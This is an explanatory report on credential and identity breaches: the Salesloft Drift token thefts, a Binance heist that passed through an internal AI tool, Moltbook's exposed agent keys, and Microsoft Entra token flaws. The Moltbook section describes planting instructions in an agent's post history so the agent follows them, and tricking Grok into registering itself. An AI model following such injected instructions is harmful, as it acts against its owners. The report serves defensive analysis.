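| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke all of Drift's Salesforce tokens |
| 26 August | Google publishes its report |
| 28 August | Google confirms the theft of email tokens and widens its warning to every service connected to Drift |
| 7 September | Salesloft's integration with Salesforce resumes |

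*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the report of Google's threat intelligence group, gives the dates of the thefts. Salesloft described the earlier steps after an investigation by Mandiant, Google's incident response company. According to the statement quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, the attacker downloaded material from several code repositories, added a guest user and set up automated workflows. Field Effect, a security company, dates Salesloft's confirmation to 19 August, and SecurityWeek gives the date when the integration resumed.

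CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* linked the thefts to a "third-party AI agent", but no published account describes Drift's language model as involved. Tokens with the same permissions stolen from an ordinary calendar program would have worked the same way.

How the attacker got from GitHub to the tokens remains unclear. In September, CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the attacker got into the GitHub account or the AWS environment, or why the tokens were there. The attacker may have used the workflows, since the October attacker at LiteLLM stole secrets with similar jobs, but Salesloft has not said this happened at Drift.

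### What the thieves looked for

The thieves first counted the records of companies, potential sales, users and support cases in a customer's Salesforce account, then exported the data. In one query that Google published, they requested details of active users, starting with the most recent logins. In another, they requested up to 10,000 support cases.

Larsen and colleagues think the thieves mainly wanted to find more credentials. After exporting the data, the thieves searched it for AWS keys, passwords and tokens for Snowflake, a cloud data service.

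Support cases are a good place for a thief to look because people paste credentials into them. For example, a customer whose backup script keeps failing might send the whole script, including an AWS key, to a software company's support team. The company stores the message in Salesforce, where a thief with Drift's token can read it. The thief then has a key to the AWS account of a customer who may never have heard of Drift.

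Such keys are easy to find in a large export. Larsen and colleagues advise companies to search their own records for "AKIA", which marks a long-term AWS key, and for words such as "password" and "secret", but a thief can run the same search. A long-term AWS key also keeps working after the Drift token that exposed it has expired.

Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The Hacker News (2025) later reported that 22 companies had confirmed by September that they were affected. Some of the organisations Google counted may have lost nothing, and other affected companies may not have said so publicly. Google's report does not give the number of records or working credentials that any one customer lost.

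The email thefts were much smaller. Google found that the attackers had accessed a "very small number" of Workspace accounts, all of which their owners had specifically connected to Drift. Each stolen email token exposed only the account that had granted it, not other mailboxes at the same company, whereas a Salesforce token could expose records about thousands of people.

### Revoking access for hundreds of customers

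On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active access and refresh token for the Drift application. They could do this centrally because Salesforce had issued all the tokens to the same application. If each customer had needed to find and cancel its own connection, slow or unaware companies would have been exposed for longer.

The central revocation also cut off customers whose data had not been stolen. Salesforce removed Drift from its app marketplace and then, according to Field Effect, disabled all of its integrations with Salesloft. Cutting off these customers was reasonable because nobody yet knew which tokens the thieves had copied.

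Salesforce had no control over tokens that other services had issued. Google's first report repeated Salesloft's view that customers who did not connect Drift to Salesforce were safe. Two days later, Google found that the thieves had also used tokens for Drift Email 19 days earlier. It revoked those tokens, disabled the connection between Workspace and Drift, and advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

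The credentials in the stolen records were harder still to revoke, because they belonged to many different owners.

| Credential | Who could revoke it |
|---|---|
| Drift's Salesforce tokens | Salesforce and Salesloft, for all customers at once |
| Drift Email's Google tokens | Google, for every user it identified |
| Tokens and keys for other services connected to Drift | Each customer or the service concerned |
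| Keys and passwords in exported records | The owner of each account, sometimes a customer's own customer |

Suppose 700 companies had each connected Drift to three services, including Salesforce, and each had five working keys in its support records (the per-company numbers are invented). Salesforce could cancel its 700 connections in one operation, but that would leave 1,400 connections at other services and 3,500 keys that someone would have to find before revoking. The clean-up can therefore last much longer than the break-in. Owners of leaked keys are also often slow to revoke them.

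A vendor can prepare for this by keeping a list of every connection, with the service that issued its token and the person to contact. A company can make its clean-up easier by removing credentials from support cases when the cases arrive.

### Binance: three engineers and a deployment token

Binance published its account of the theft on 3 November 2026. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes that account at length and keeps its labels for the three engineers whose computers the attackers used.

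In June, Engineer A, who worked on the infrastructure for Binance's wallets, clicked a malicious search advertisement and installed a tampered copy of Homebrew, a tool for installing software. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the related credentials. The attackers could no longer use the credentials they had copied, but they had learned what Engineer A and his colleagues worked on.

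In September, a fake recruiter contacted Engineer B through a real job site. During the second interview, Engineer B downloaded a programming exercise onto his work computer. The exercise contained malware that replaced part of a legitimate development tool and connected to the attackers' server. Binance's security software did not detect the malware.

On 20 October, the attackers accessed an internal AI tool from Engineer B's computer and used the tool to take over the computers of Engineers A and C, who also worked on the wallets. On Engineer A's computer, they found a token that let its holder deploy containers, which are packaged programs that run on a company's servers.

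Nine days later, they logged on to Engineer C's computer and used Engineer A's credentials to deploy a container with a malicious script. The script let them use the internal service that signs transactions for Binance's hot wallets, which are connected to the internet. Between 20:05 and 20:09 UTC, five of those wallets sent 233.46 million XRP, a cryptocurrency, to an address the attackers controlled.

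Greig (2026), in *Binance CEO says 'months-long campaign' led to $6.3 billion theft*, reports that the first transfers totaled almost $400 million. Another $1.4 billion in bitcoin left after Binance had begun to investigate. In all, $6.34 billion was stolen.

The FBI and other US agencies blamed TraderTraitor, a hacking group that works for the North Korean state. North Korea denied any role. Binance's findings are preliminary, and it has hired an outside company to check them.

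### What the AI tool contributed

Public reports do not say what the AI tool was for, which systems it could access or whose credentials it used. They also do not say whether a language model followed the attackers' instructions, and the tool may not have been an AI agent.

At least two explanations fit the published facts. The tool may have had permission to run commands on many employees' computers, so anyone logged in as Engineer B could have used it to run commands on his colleagues' computers. In that case, narrower permissions for the tool would have prevented the attack. Or the attackers may have used Engineer B's access to put something malicious into the tool, which the other two engineers then ran. Preventing that would have required checks on what one employee could share with another.

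Binance later rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which suggests the controls were part of the problem but doesn't show what was wrong with them. Its first statement about the theft, *Security Incident Update*, mentions an engineer's compromised laptop and a service container but no AI tool.

In the sequence that Binance describes, the attackers used the tool to get from one engineer's computer to two others, and used the deployment token to get from there to the signing service. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, gives the tool a larger part, opening with the claim that the attackers used it to take control of the wallets. It's also uncertain whether they needed the tool, because in June they had infected Engineer A's previous computer with a search advertisement.

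Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, makes a similar point in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. Segal lists a poisoned package manager, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an over-broad deployment permission, and says "none of it required a model". In Segal's view, the attack was new in that the victim had AI.

Segal also calls this the first large incident in which the public record raises the question of what hackers can do with a company's AI tools. This is true only of the tools themselves, because the Drift thefts had already shown what hackers could do with an AI product's tokens.

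Segal's main advice is to run unfamiliar code on a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user can delete afterwards. If Engineer B had used one that held none of his work logins, the malware could not have used his access to the AI tool. Segal adds that an employee in this position has a reason to keep quiet, since reporting the problem means admitting to a job search. Segal does not know whether that happened at Binance, but a company could easily promise not to punish such reports.

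### Revoking access while the money was leaving

Binance detected the abnormal transfers and suspended withdrawals, but the thefts continued. Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026) explains that the attackers had used EIP-7702, a mechanism on the Ethereum blockchain that lets an account delegate some of its powers to a program on the blockchain. They created these delegations while they could use the signing service, and could then move assets without going through Binance's usual withdrawal system.

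Revoking the deployment token would not have cancelled those delegations either, because they existed on the blockchain, outside any identity server that Binance ran. During the attack, the company had to work out how to revoke them. Its wallets used distributed signing, so no single private key could cancel a delegation immediately. Distributed signing also makes a key harder to steal, and Binance found no evidence that any wallet's private key had leaked.

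The last unauthorised transfer went through at 23:56 UTC, almost four hours after the first. Binance finished revoking the delegation for one of the wallets at 00:10. By 3 November, Binance and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total.

In both thefts, the attackers used a temporary credential to gain access that outlasted it. Drift's tokens let them obtain keys from support records, and Engineer A's token let them obtain delegations on a blockchain. An incident plan that covers only the original credential would not address those keys or delegations. Binance could have prepared and rehearsed a way to cancel delegations, and it says it has since taken steps to respond faster.

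### Why the logs showed a legitimate identity

A service logs the identity tied to a credential, regardless of who uses it. The thieves sent requests to Salesforce with Drift's tokens, so the requests were logged under the Drift application and the "Drift connection user", the account Drift used, both of which had permission to access Salesforce. Binance has not published its logs, but a server that accepted Engineer A's token would normally have recorded the deployment as Engineer A's.

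Investigators therefore have to look at how someone used the credential. The thieves at Salesforce tried to hide this by deleting the records of their query jobs, but the underlying logs survived. Those logs gave customers several things to check:

- **Network address:** Google lists 20 addresses, 18 of them exit points of Tor, a network that hides where its users are. A business service such as Drift has little reason to connect through Tor.
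- **Program name:** some requests came from a program that identified itself as "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher". Callers choose this name themselves, so a more careful thief could have copied Drift's.
- **Queries:** a chat agent that usually looks up one visitor at a time would seldom count every support case and then request 10,000 of them.

An alert on unusual queries is harder to avoid than one on names or addresses, because the thief has to run large queries to take large amounts of data. But the alert works only if the agent's normal behaviour is fairly regular. If Drift copied records in bulk every night, a large export would look less strange. An agent that writes its own queries would be even harder to monitor this way, because a new kind of query might come from a user asking a new kind of question.

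Salesforce was better placed than any one customer to spot the pattern because it could compare an application's requests across hundreds of customers. A single customer might see only a few odd requests from an application it trusted. An unfamiliar program using Drift's tokens at many companies in the same week would stand out to Salesforce. Google published its list of addresses six days after the revocation, so customers could use it to investigate the theft but not to prevent it.

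The most useful clue at Binance may have been that the attackers used Engineer A's credentials from Engineer C's computer. A system with a record of which computer belonged to whom could have blocked the deployment or prompted Engineer A to confirm it. The published accounts do not specify whether Binance had such a check. Its staff noticed the large transfers, but too late to protect the first wallets, because cryptocurrency transfers are hard to reverse.

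### Limits that might have prevented the thefts

| Limit | Salesloft Drift | Binance |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower scope | Would have protected support cases, if Drift could work without them | Would have blocked this route, if the token could not deploy anything with access to the signing service |
| Shorter lifetime | Little help if the thieves could use the refresh tokens | Little help while the attackers controlled Engineer A's computer |
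| Network restrictions | Would have blocked the requests from Tor | Little help against a request from a company computer, but could have kept new containers away from the signing service |
| Proof of possession | Would have helped if the private key was out of reach | Would have made the attackers work from Engineer A's computer |
| Human approval | Practical for large exports only | Could have stopped the deployment or the signing, if the attackers did not control the approver's device |

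Narrower permissions are the most convincing remedy for Drift, but the reports do not list the permissions that customers had granted. A company that used Drift only to record sales enquiries could have denied it access to support cases. The thieves would still have taken names and contact details, but far fewer passwords and keys. A company that wanted Drift to answer questions about open support cases would have had to accept more risk or let it read only each case's status, not the messages.

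How much short token lifetimes would have helped depends on details that Salesloft has not published. The thefts lasted at least ten days. If each access token had worked for an hour and the thieves could not renew it, they would have had to return to Drift's systems repeatedly for new ones. But they also had the refresh tokens, and any credential that Drift needed to use those tokens may have been in the same cloud account. Even an hour is long enough to export many records.

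A rule that accepted Drift's tokens only from Drift's own servers would have blocked the Tor connections. The thieves might have got around it by sending requests from inside Drift's AWS account, if they could run programs there. They could also have defeated proof of possession by copying the private key, if Drift stored it beside the tokens. A key kept in hardware would have forced them to stay inside Drift's systems, where Salesloft had a better chance of noticing them.

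At Binance, the attackers controlled Engineer A's computer, so they could probably have collected a new deployment token whenever the old one expired, and used any private key that the computer could use without its owner's approval. Network rules could still have helped by letting only a fixed set of approved programs contact the signing service. A newly deployed container would then have been unable to request a signature, even though the token that deployed it was valid.

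Engineer A may have needed a powerful token, since deploying wallet software appears to have been part of the job. If so, narrowing the token's scope would have interfered with legitimate work, and requiring a second person's approval would have been more practical. That person would have had to approve on a device the attackers did not control, and the attackers already controlled three engineers' computers.

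Requiring a person to approve every large withdrawal would have missed the delegations, because they moved no money when the attackers created them. The signing service would also have had to hold delegations for approval and show the approver, in plain words, that signing one would let an outside program move the wallet's assets.

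## An agent registry that exposed its keys: Moltbook

In January 2026, anyone on the internet could have copied the key of every agent on Moltbook, because the site had left its database open. Unlike the thieves who reached the records of Drift's customers, an attacker would not have had to enter a vendor's cloud account first. Moltbook is a forum modelled on Reddit where AI agents post, comment and vote, and people are officially limited to watching. It also works as a small identity server for these agents.

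Matt Schlicht, an entrepreneur, launched Moltbook in late January. Many of its agents ran OpenClaw on their owners' computers. Schlicht said publicly that AI had written all of the site's code.

### How an agent joined

An owner gave their agent instruction files from Moltbook's site, and the agent used them to register. Moltbook then returned an API key, a claim link and a verification code, according to *Moltbook Registration*, part of the documentation for HOL's separate agent registry. The account stayed in a "pending claim" state until the owner claimed the agent by posting on X.

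That post showed only that a person or program controlled an X account. Gizmodo's *It Turns Out ‘Social Media for AI Agents’ Is a Security Nightmare* reports that Jameson O'Reilly, a security researcher, tricked xAI's chatbot Grok into creating and verifying its own Moltbook account.

From then on, the agent sent its API key with each request. Moltbook identified the agent by that key alone, so anyone who had the key could act as the agent.

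### The open database

Moltbook stored its data in Supabase, a database service that websites can query directly from a visitor's browser. The browser needs a key to do this, so anyone who inspects the page can see the key. That is normally safe because rules called row-level security determine which records each caller may read or change. Moltbook hadn't set up those rules, so the public key gave every visitor administrator access.

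O'Reilly and the security company Wiz found the problem independently. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, published on 2 February, counts about 4.75 million exposed records, including:

- API keys for 1.5 million agents, with their claim tokens and verification codes
- 35,000 email addresses
- 4,060 private conversations between agents, some containing working credentials for other services, such as OpenAI keys

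A sign-up list for a planned developer product accounted for 29,631 of the email addresses. The owners table held personal information on about 17,000 people, so either most of its records had no email address or the two lists overlapped.

Wiz could also change records. It replaced the title and text of an existing post with a test message after Moltbook had blocked access to the agents' keys.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
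|---|---|
| 31 January, 21:48 | Wiz contacts Moltbook's maintainer on X |
| 22:06 | Wiz reports that anyone can read the agents' keys and owners' email addresses |
| 23:29 | The first fix closes the tables of agents, owners and site administrators |
| 1 February, 00:13 | The second fix closes messages, notifications, votes and follows |
| 00:31 | Wiz finds that it can still change posts |
| 00:44 | The third fix blocks changes |
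| 00:50 | Wiz finds more open tables, including the developer sign-up list |
| 01:00 | The final fix closes the remaining tables |

The fix was in place just under three hours after Wiz's report, but O'Reilly told Gizmodo that Schlicht answered his warning by saying he would have AI try to fix the problem. Tech Newsday's *Moltbook backend misconfiguration allowed takeover of AI agents* (2026) adds that O'Reilly sent instructions and then heard nothing for a day. He thought two database commands would have been enough.

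Closing the database did not disable any keys people had already copied. O'Reilly pointed out that resetting them would lock every agent out, and that Moltbook could not send replacements unless it had recorded a way to contact each owner. He assumed that the old keys still worked, but he may have been speaking before Moltbook went offline and reset them all, as VKTR's *Moltbook, "the homepage for the agent internet"* reports. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) dates the site's restart to 3 February, after about 44 hours offline. Owners then had to reconnect their agents by hand.

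### Evidence of access and evidence of theft

Two demonstrations show that outsiders could exploit the flaw. Wiz edited a post. The news site 404 Media, which broke the story in *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent*, changed O'Reilly's account with his permission. Neither Wiz nor O'Reilly reported any attacker doing the same.

That is weak evidence that nobody copied the exposed keys. A thief would have used the same public key as every ordinary visitor, and the published accounts do not draw on the database's access logs, where an investigator would look for bulk copying. People could have copied 1.5 million keys, but the number they did copy is unknown. The site was only a few days old, which limits how long anyone had to copy them.

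### What one key allowed

An attacker with one agent's key could post, comment and send messages as that agent. O'Reilly said, for example, that an attacker could have used the agent of Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, to promote a cryptocurrency scam.

The key worked only on Moltbook and did not give access to the owner's email or files. But an OpenClaw agent may have access to both, and O'Reilly described how an attacker could reach them through the agent. The attacker uses the stolen key to post instructions under the agent's name. When the real agent next connects and reads its post history, it may mistake the instructions for its own earlier plans and follow them.

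O'Reilly said an attacker could also have used the claim tokens to take over any of about 1.47 million unverified accounts before their owners finished setting them up.

### What the whole table allowed

Someone who copied the whole table could do all this to every agent. They could also read the private messages and use the OpenAI keys in them, which Moltbook's reset could not revoke. Some agents had leaked secrets independently of the flaw. *Form Without Function* (2026) searched Moltbook's content and detected keys for Amazon's and Google's clouds, although its checks could not confirm every kind of credential it found.

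An attacker who could write to the database could edit a popular post without any agent's key and leave the author's name in place. Li explains that OpenClaw agents typically wake every four hours or more to browse the site, so hostile text in one prominent post could reach many of them within a day.

Prompt injection was already possible on Moltbook, because any member could post. Li cites an analysis by the Simula Research Laboratory that found injection attempts in 2.6% of the site's content. With write access, an attacker could also put such text under a trusted name, in a post that already had readers.

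The exposure also made past authorship uncertain. Edited posts and posts made with a stolen key look the same as genuine ones. Moltbook could have detected edits by comparing the database with an older backup, if it had one. A backup would not reveal a post made with a stolen key, because the site would have recorded it as the agent's from the start.

### 1.5 million agents and 17,000 owners

Wiz found about 17,000 human owners behind 1.5 million registered agents, or about 88 per owner. It concluded that Moltbook was largely "humans operating fleets of bots".

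The average is misleading. *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Gal Nagli, who led Wiz's research, had his own agent register a million accounts as a test. The Daily Wire's *Did AI Social Network Moltbook Need Humans After All* puts the number at about 500,000. If the total includes these accounts, removing them lowers the ratio to about 29 agents per owner by the first estimate, or 59 by the second. O'Reilly counted only a little over 16,000 verified accounts, roughly one per owner. Most of the rest may have been empty registrations. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) found that only 20,894 agents had posted anything by 2 February.

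The ratio is better evidence about the keys than about the owners. Moltbook did not limit how fast anyone could register, so one person with a short script could obtain a million valid keys. It would be impossible to tell from the keys alone whether they belonged to a million agents or to one script.

A key also did not show that an AI agent was using it, because a person could post to the site directly without a model. "There was no verification of identity," Ami Luttwak, Wiz's co-founder, told Reuters (Satter, 2026). *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) collected two months of data but could not determine which accounts were autonomous, which followed a person's directions and which a person operated outright.

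Li tried to use timing to tell autonomous accounts from human-influenced ones. An agent that wakes on a schedule should post at regular intervals, and a person who prompts it at odd moments should disrupt that pattern. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give about 0.2, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours give more than 1. Among 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li classed the 15.3% that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% that scored above 1 as human-influenced. The rest were unclear.

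These shares are rough because a simple script on a timer would pass as an autonomous agent. The shutdown could also skew the scores. An agent that posted every four hours for a few days, with one 44-hour gap, would score about 1.4 unless the calculation left out the gap. Li cites the restart as support for the method because accounts with irregular timing returned first. But Li also attributes a later rise in regular posting to agents that didn't have to be reconfigured, which contradicts the statement that every agent had to be.

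Li's evidence of coordination is stronger. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments in one part of the data, almost all on 5 February. When more than one of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. This suggests a single operator, although the comments were varied enough that there may have been several. The activity came two days after the reset, so the new keys had not made the accounts any more distinct.

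Moltbook later added a puzzle. According to *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), an agent that tries to post may have to solve a garbled arithmetic problem within five minutes. Ten failures lead to suspension. The puzzle makes it harder to post without a language model, but a person can write the post and have a model solve the puzzle. Limiting the number of agents per verified owner would do more to prevent mass registration, though its effectiveness would depend on how easily one person could get several X accounts.

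### Storing only a hash of each key

A registry can check an API key without keeping a copy. It shows the key to the agent once, at registration, and stores only a hash, a fixed-length value that is easy to calculate from the key but impractical to reverse. The registry then hashes the key in each request and compares the result with the stored hash. Someone who copies the table gets only hashes, which the site won't accept in place of keys. Treblle, an API software company, proposed this for Moltbook, with the hashes in a separate table that the server reads only after checking the caller's authority.

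Hashing protects the keys only if they are long and random. Suppose each has 128 random bits, which gives about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. An attacker who tried a trillion guesses a second against all 1.5 million hashes would need about seven trillion years, on average, to find one key. Hashing would do little to protect Moltbook's verification codes. The example that Wiz published ends in four characters, and if each can be any capital letter or digit, there are only about 1.7 million combinations, so codes this short need to expire quickly instead.

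Moltbook could have kept its agents' keys secret by hashing them, but it could not have hashed the email addresses or private messages, because the site has to be able to read or display them.

Hashing the keys also would not have stopped an attacker with write access. They could replace an agent's stored hash with the hash of a key they had made up, and the site would accept that key and reject the agent's. The owner might notice the lockout, unless the attacker restored the old hash. A registry can block this substitution by calculating each hash from the key, the agent's identifier and a secret kept outside the database. Without the secret, the attacker cannot calculate a valid hash, and the identifier prevents them from reusing a hash from an agent of their own. They could still edit posts directly.

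*Agents run amok* (Kirk, 2026), written for the identity company Okta, recommends replacing long-lived keys with short-lived tokens. But a thief could keep copying new tokens until someone closed off access to the database, just as they could at a compromised gateway.

### Storing only public keys

In the other design, the registry never receives a secret. Each agent keeps a private key and registers the matching public key, which can check signatures but cannot make them. The agent signs each request to prove that it holds the private key. StrongDM's *AI Agent Identity Directory* is a public registry of this kind, although its front page listed only two agents and one active key.

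An attacker who copied Moltbook's table could not then have used it to post as someone else. If the site had also kept the signature with each post, other agents could have checked it before reading, and the check would have failed if even one word had been changed. These signatures would have settled much of the doubt about who wrote each post. They do not make a post safe to read, since a hostile agent can sign its own prompt injection.

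With write access, an attacker could replace an agent's public key with their own, sign new posts in its name and re-sign altered versions of old ones. Only agents that had saved the original public key would notice. This would give the attacker almost as much power as someone who can forge tokens from a trusted issuer.

*SAGA* (2025) and *MAGIQ* (2026), two research designs for agent registries, address this by having the user sign the agent's public keys. The registry checks those signatures at registration and stores the agent's record with a link to its user. A substituted key would lack a valid signature from the user. But whoever checks the signature must get the user's public key from somewhere the attacker can't change, or the attacker can replace that key too. Other proposals, such as AgentDID and Vouchsafe, avoid a central registry. None of these signatures would stop an attacker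 from deleting posts or changing vote counts in Moltbook's database.

Using public keys also makes each owner responsible for protecting a private key, and many OpenClaw users were not ready for that. Kirk reports that O'Reilly found OpenClaw control panels open to the internet, with API keys, tokens and signing keys in their settings. But a thief would have to find and copy those keys one installation at a time, while Moltbook kept 1.5 million keys in one table.

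## An identity server whose tokens could be forged: Microsoft Entra and Storm-0558

Moltbook's keys worked only on Moltbook, but Microsoft's identity server, Entra ID, issues tokens for email, documents, cloud computing and many outside applications, so a failure there can reach all of them. Each organisation that uses Entra has its own section, called a tenant, which holds its users, programs and settings. In July 2025, the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found a flaw that would have let an attacker act as any administrator in almost any tenant. Two years earlier, hackers linked to the Chinese government had used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read US officials' email.

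Neither case is known to have involved an AI agent, but Entra now issues identities to agents as well as people, so agents depend on it too.

### Stealing a token and controlling the issuer

A thief who copies Dana's five-minute token can create invoices as Dana until it expires, but can't pay them or open her mailbox.

Suppose a thief has the private key that a company's identity server uses to sign tokens. The thief can write and sign a token that names the finance director and permits payments. The accounting system checks the signature against the server's published key, and the check passes. This works even if the finance director hasn't logged in and there is no real token to steal. The thief can also use the key to forge tokens for email and payroll if those systems trust the same identity server.

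The thief can also forge an administrator's token and use it to make lasting changes. They might register a new agent called "invoice-agent-2", allow it to pay suppliers and create a credential for it. From then on, the identity server issues genuine tokens to that agent. Replacing the signing key stops the forged tokens but not the new agent, which can keep renewing its tokens until somebody finds it in the register and deletes it.

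An attacker can get this power without the signing key, for instance by taking over an administrator's account. Mollema got it through a service that skipped one of the checks on a token.

### What actor tokens were

Microsoft's services sometimes need to act for a user at another Microsoft service. *One Token to rule them all* (Mollema, 2025) describes how Exchange, Microsoft's email service, does this. Exchange first requests what Mollema calls an actor token, which allows it to impersonate other identities but doesn't name the user. Exchange then writes a second token itself, which names the user and contains the actor token.

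| | Actor token | Outer token |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | Microsoft's token service | The service that impersonates the user |
| Signature | Yes | None |
| What it identifies | The service and its tenant | The user and the user's tenant |
| Lifetime | 24 hours | Five minutes in Mollema's example |

Because the outer token had no signature, anyone with an actor token could write as many outer tokens as they liked, each for a different user. When an outer token expired after five minutes, they could simply write another. Nobody could revoke an actor token during its 24-hour lifetime. Actor tokens also bypassed Conditional Access, the rules customers can set to, for example, restrict logins to approved devices.

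This was risky even without a further flaw, because one leaked actor token could expose every user in a tenant. A customer could also get an actor token by adding a credential to the account that represented Exchange in its own tenant and using it to request one. Mollema did so in a test tenant.

### The missing tenant check

Azure AD Graph, an older interface for managing Entra, accepted these tokens but failed to check that the tenant in the signed actor token matched the tenant in the unsigned outer one. Mollema changed the outer token to name a different tenant and expected a refusal. Instead, the interface reported that the user did not exist in that tenant, which meant it had accepted the token. When he supplied the internal number of a user who did exist there, it returned the tenant's data.

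Every other check could pass, because the signature was genuine, the token had not expired and Azure AD Graph was the right audience. The actor token also carried the identifier of the tenant it was for, but the interface didn't act on it.

An attacker needed only the target tenant's identifier, which is public, and the internal number of one of its users. Microsoft assigned those numbers in sequence, so Mollema estimated that guessing one would take minutes to hours.

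Guest accounts offered a faster way. When someone from company B joins company A's tenant as a guest, A's tenant stores that person's number from B. An attacker who could read A's guest list could use that number to enter B, read B's guest list and continue. If each tenant led to ten new ones, five rounds would reach 100,000. Mollema thinks an attacker could have collected, within minutes, the information needed to enter most of the world's tenants. Microsoft's own tenant would probably have been among the first, because its consultants are often guests of its customers. He tested the individual steps in his own tenants but not the spread, so the speed is an estimate.

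### What an attacker could have done, and what the logs showed

An attacker impersonating an ordinary user could have read personal details, group memberships, security settings, the permissions of every application and the recovery keys for encrypted laptops. Impersonating a Global Administrator, who controls a whole tenant, would have let them change any of this.

An attacker could have created a user, made it a Global Administrator and logged in normally to Microsoft 365, Azure or an outside application that relied on the tenant. They could also have added a credential to an existing application and used its permissions to copy email. In either case, their access would have continued after a fix to Azure AD Graph, because they would no longer have needed an actor token.

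The victim could have seen very little of this. Entra did not log requests for actor tokens, and any such log would have been in the attacker's tenant. Entra also had no record of the outer tokens, because whoever created them never contacted it. Azure AD Graph did not log individual requests, so an attacker could read the whole directory without leaving a record.

Changes usually appeared in the victim's audit log, but under the name of a real administrator. The one giveaway Mollema found was that the entries combined the administrator's login name with the display name of a Microsoft service, such as "Office 365 Exchange Online". He published a search query for this combination. It excludes group changes because Microsoft's products sometimes use actor tokens to make those changes legitimately.

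Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July 2025, and Microsoft fixed it worldwide three days later. In August, Microsoft stopped customers from using credentials like his to get actor tokens for Azure AD Graph. The flaw became public as CVE-2025-55241 on 4 September. Microsoft's advisory, *Azure Entra Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2025), lists the flaw as fully mitigated, with nothing for customers to do. On 18 September, Microsoft raised the flaw's severity score from 9.0 to 10.0, the maximum, because it had wrongly rated the attack as complex.

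Microsoft found no abuse in its internal records, and the advisory marks the flaw as not exploited. This is better evidence than any customer could gather, because Microsoft runs the interface and customers had no log of reads. The strength of the evidence depends on how far back Microsoft's records went and how detailed they were, which neither the advisory nor Mollema's account specifies.

No setting in a customer's tenant would have prevented the attack. A customer could only have limited the harm afterwards, by noticing and removing a new administrator or credential.

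### Agent identities, and a role that reached too far

Microsoft Entra Agent ID gives AI agents their own identities in a tenant, so administrators can set access rules for them and retire them. It was still in preview in April 2026, when the identity security company Silverfort described it in *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach*. An administrator starts from a blueprint, a template from which Entra creates agent identities. Each agent identity is a special kind of service principal, the account that represents a program within a tenant.

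Microsoft created a role called Agent ID Administrator to manage agent identities. Microsoft documented the role as limited to agents, but Silverfort found that someone with the role could make themselves the owner of service principals unrelated to agents. An owner can add a credential to a service principal and then log in as it. In Silverfort's demonstration, a test user with only this role took over a service principal that was a Global Administrator.

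Silverfort attributes this to Microsoft building agent identities on top of service principals without limiting the permission to change owners to agent service principals only. The researchers inferred this from the role's behaviour and listed permissions. A similar attempt failed on application objects, the definitions from which Entra creates ordinary service principals.

Microsoft confirmed the behaviour on 26 March, 25 days after Silverfort reported it, and finished rolling out a fix on 9 April. People with the role can no longer change the owners of service principals that don't belong to agents. Microsoft paid Silverfort a bounty and agreed to correct the administration page, which had not marked the role as privileged. Without that mark, a company might have given the role to staff it would not have trusted with the whole tenant.

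This flaw was much harder for an outsider to use than Mollema's, because the attacker first needed an account with the role, and few organisations had assigned it. But targets were common, as about 99% of the tenants that Silverfort examined had at least one privileged service principal. Slightly more than half used agent identities, and almost half of those had over 100 such identities. These tenants were Silverfort's customers, so they may not resemble other organisations. Silverfort reports no real attack.

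An attacker who took this route would have used genuine tokens that Entra issued to the captured program, so a new signing key would not have stopped them. The owner would have had to remove the added credential and the false owner.

### The 2023 theft of a Microsoft signing key

Storm-0558 is Microsoft's name for the group that stole one of the company's signing keys. The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board was a US government panel of officials and industry experts, and it interviewed 20 organisations, including Microsoft.

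Microsoft created the key in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer accounts, the kind people use for personal email. It planned to retire the key in March 2021. But it replaced consumer keys by hand, and it stopped in 2021 after a major cloud outage linked to that process. Staff received no alerts about the age of active keys. Microsoft's services still accepted the key in 2023, more than two years after it should have been retired.

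The key should have worked only for consumer accounts. Microsoft had started listing the signing keys of its consumer and business systems at one address because customers asked for it, but it did not adequately update the software libraries that had to distinguish the two sets. Exchange Online therefore accepted a token for a government mailbox signed with a consumer key. Bertocci warned of nearly the same weakness, in which one compromised key is enough because a service cannot tell what each published key is for.

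With the key and this flaw, the group could open essentially any Exchange Online mailbox. It chose 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Microsoft believes the group limited its targets to avoid detection. The key would also have worked on other applications that trusted it, but Microsoft found no sign that the group used it there.

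The State Department noticed the intrusion on 15 June 2023. Its security staff had written an alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that compared the programs opening each mailbox with the usual pattern. The alert relied on a log that Microsoft sold only with a premium licence. The Commerce Department did not have that licence and learned of its breach from Microsoft on 23 June. Microsoft could turn on the logging then, but it could not supply earlier records.

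Forged tokens are easy to mistake for stolen ones. Microsoft first assumed that the group had infected devices or stolen credentials. British investigators spent two days collecting victims' devices because they suspected the group was copying tokens from them. Microsoft did not realise until 26 June that its identity system had never issued the tokens.

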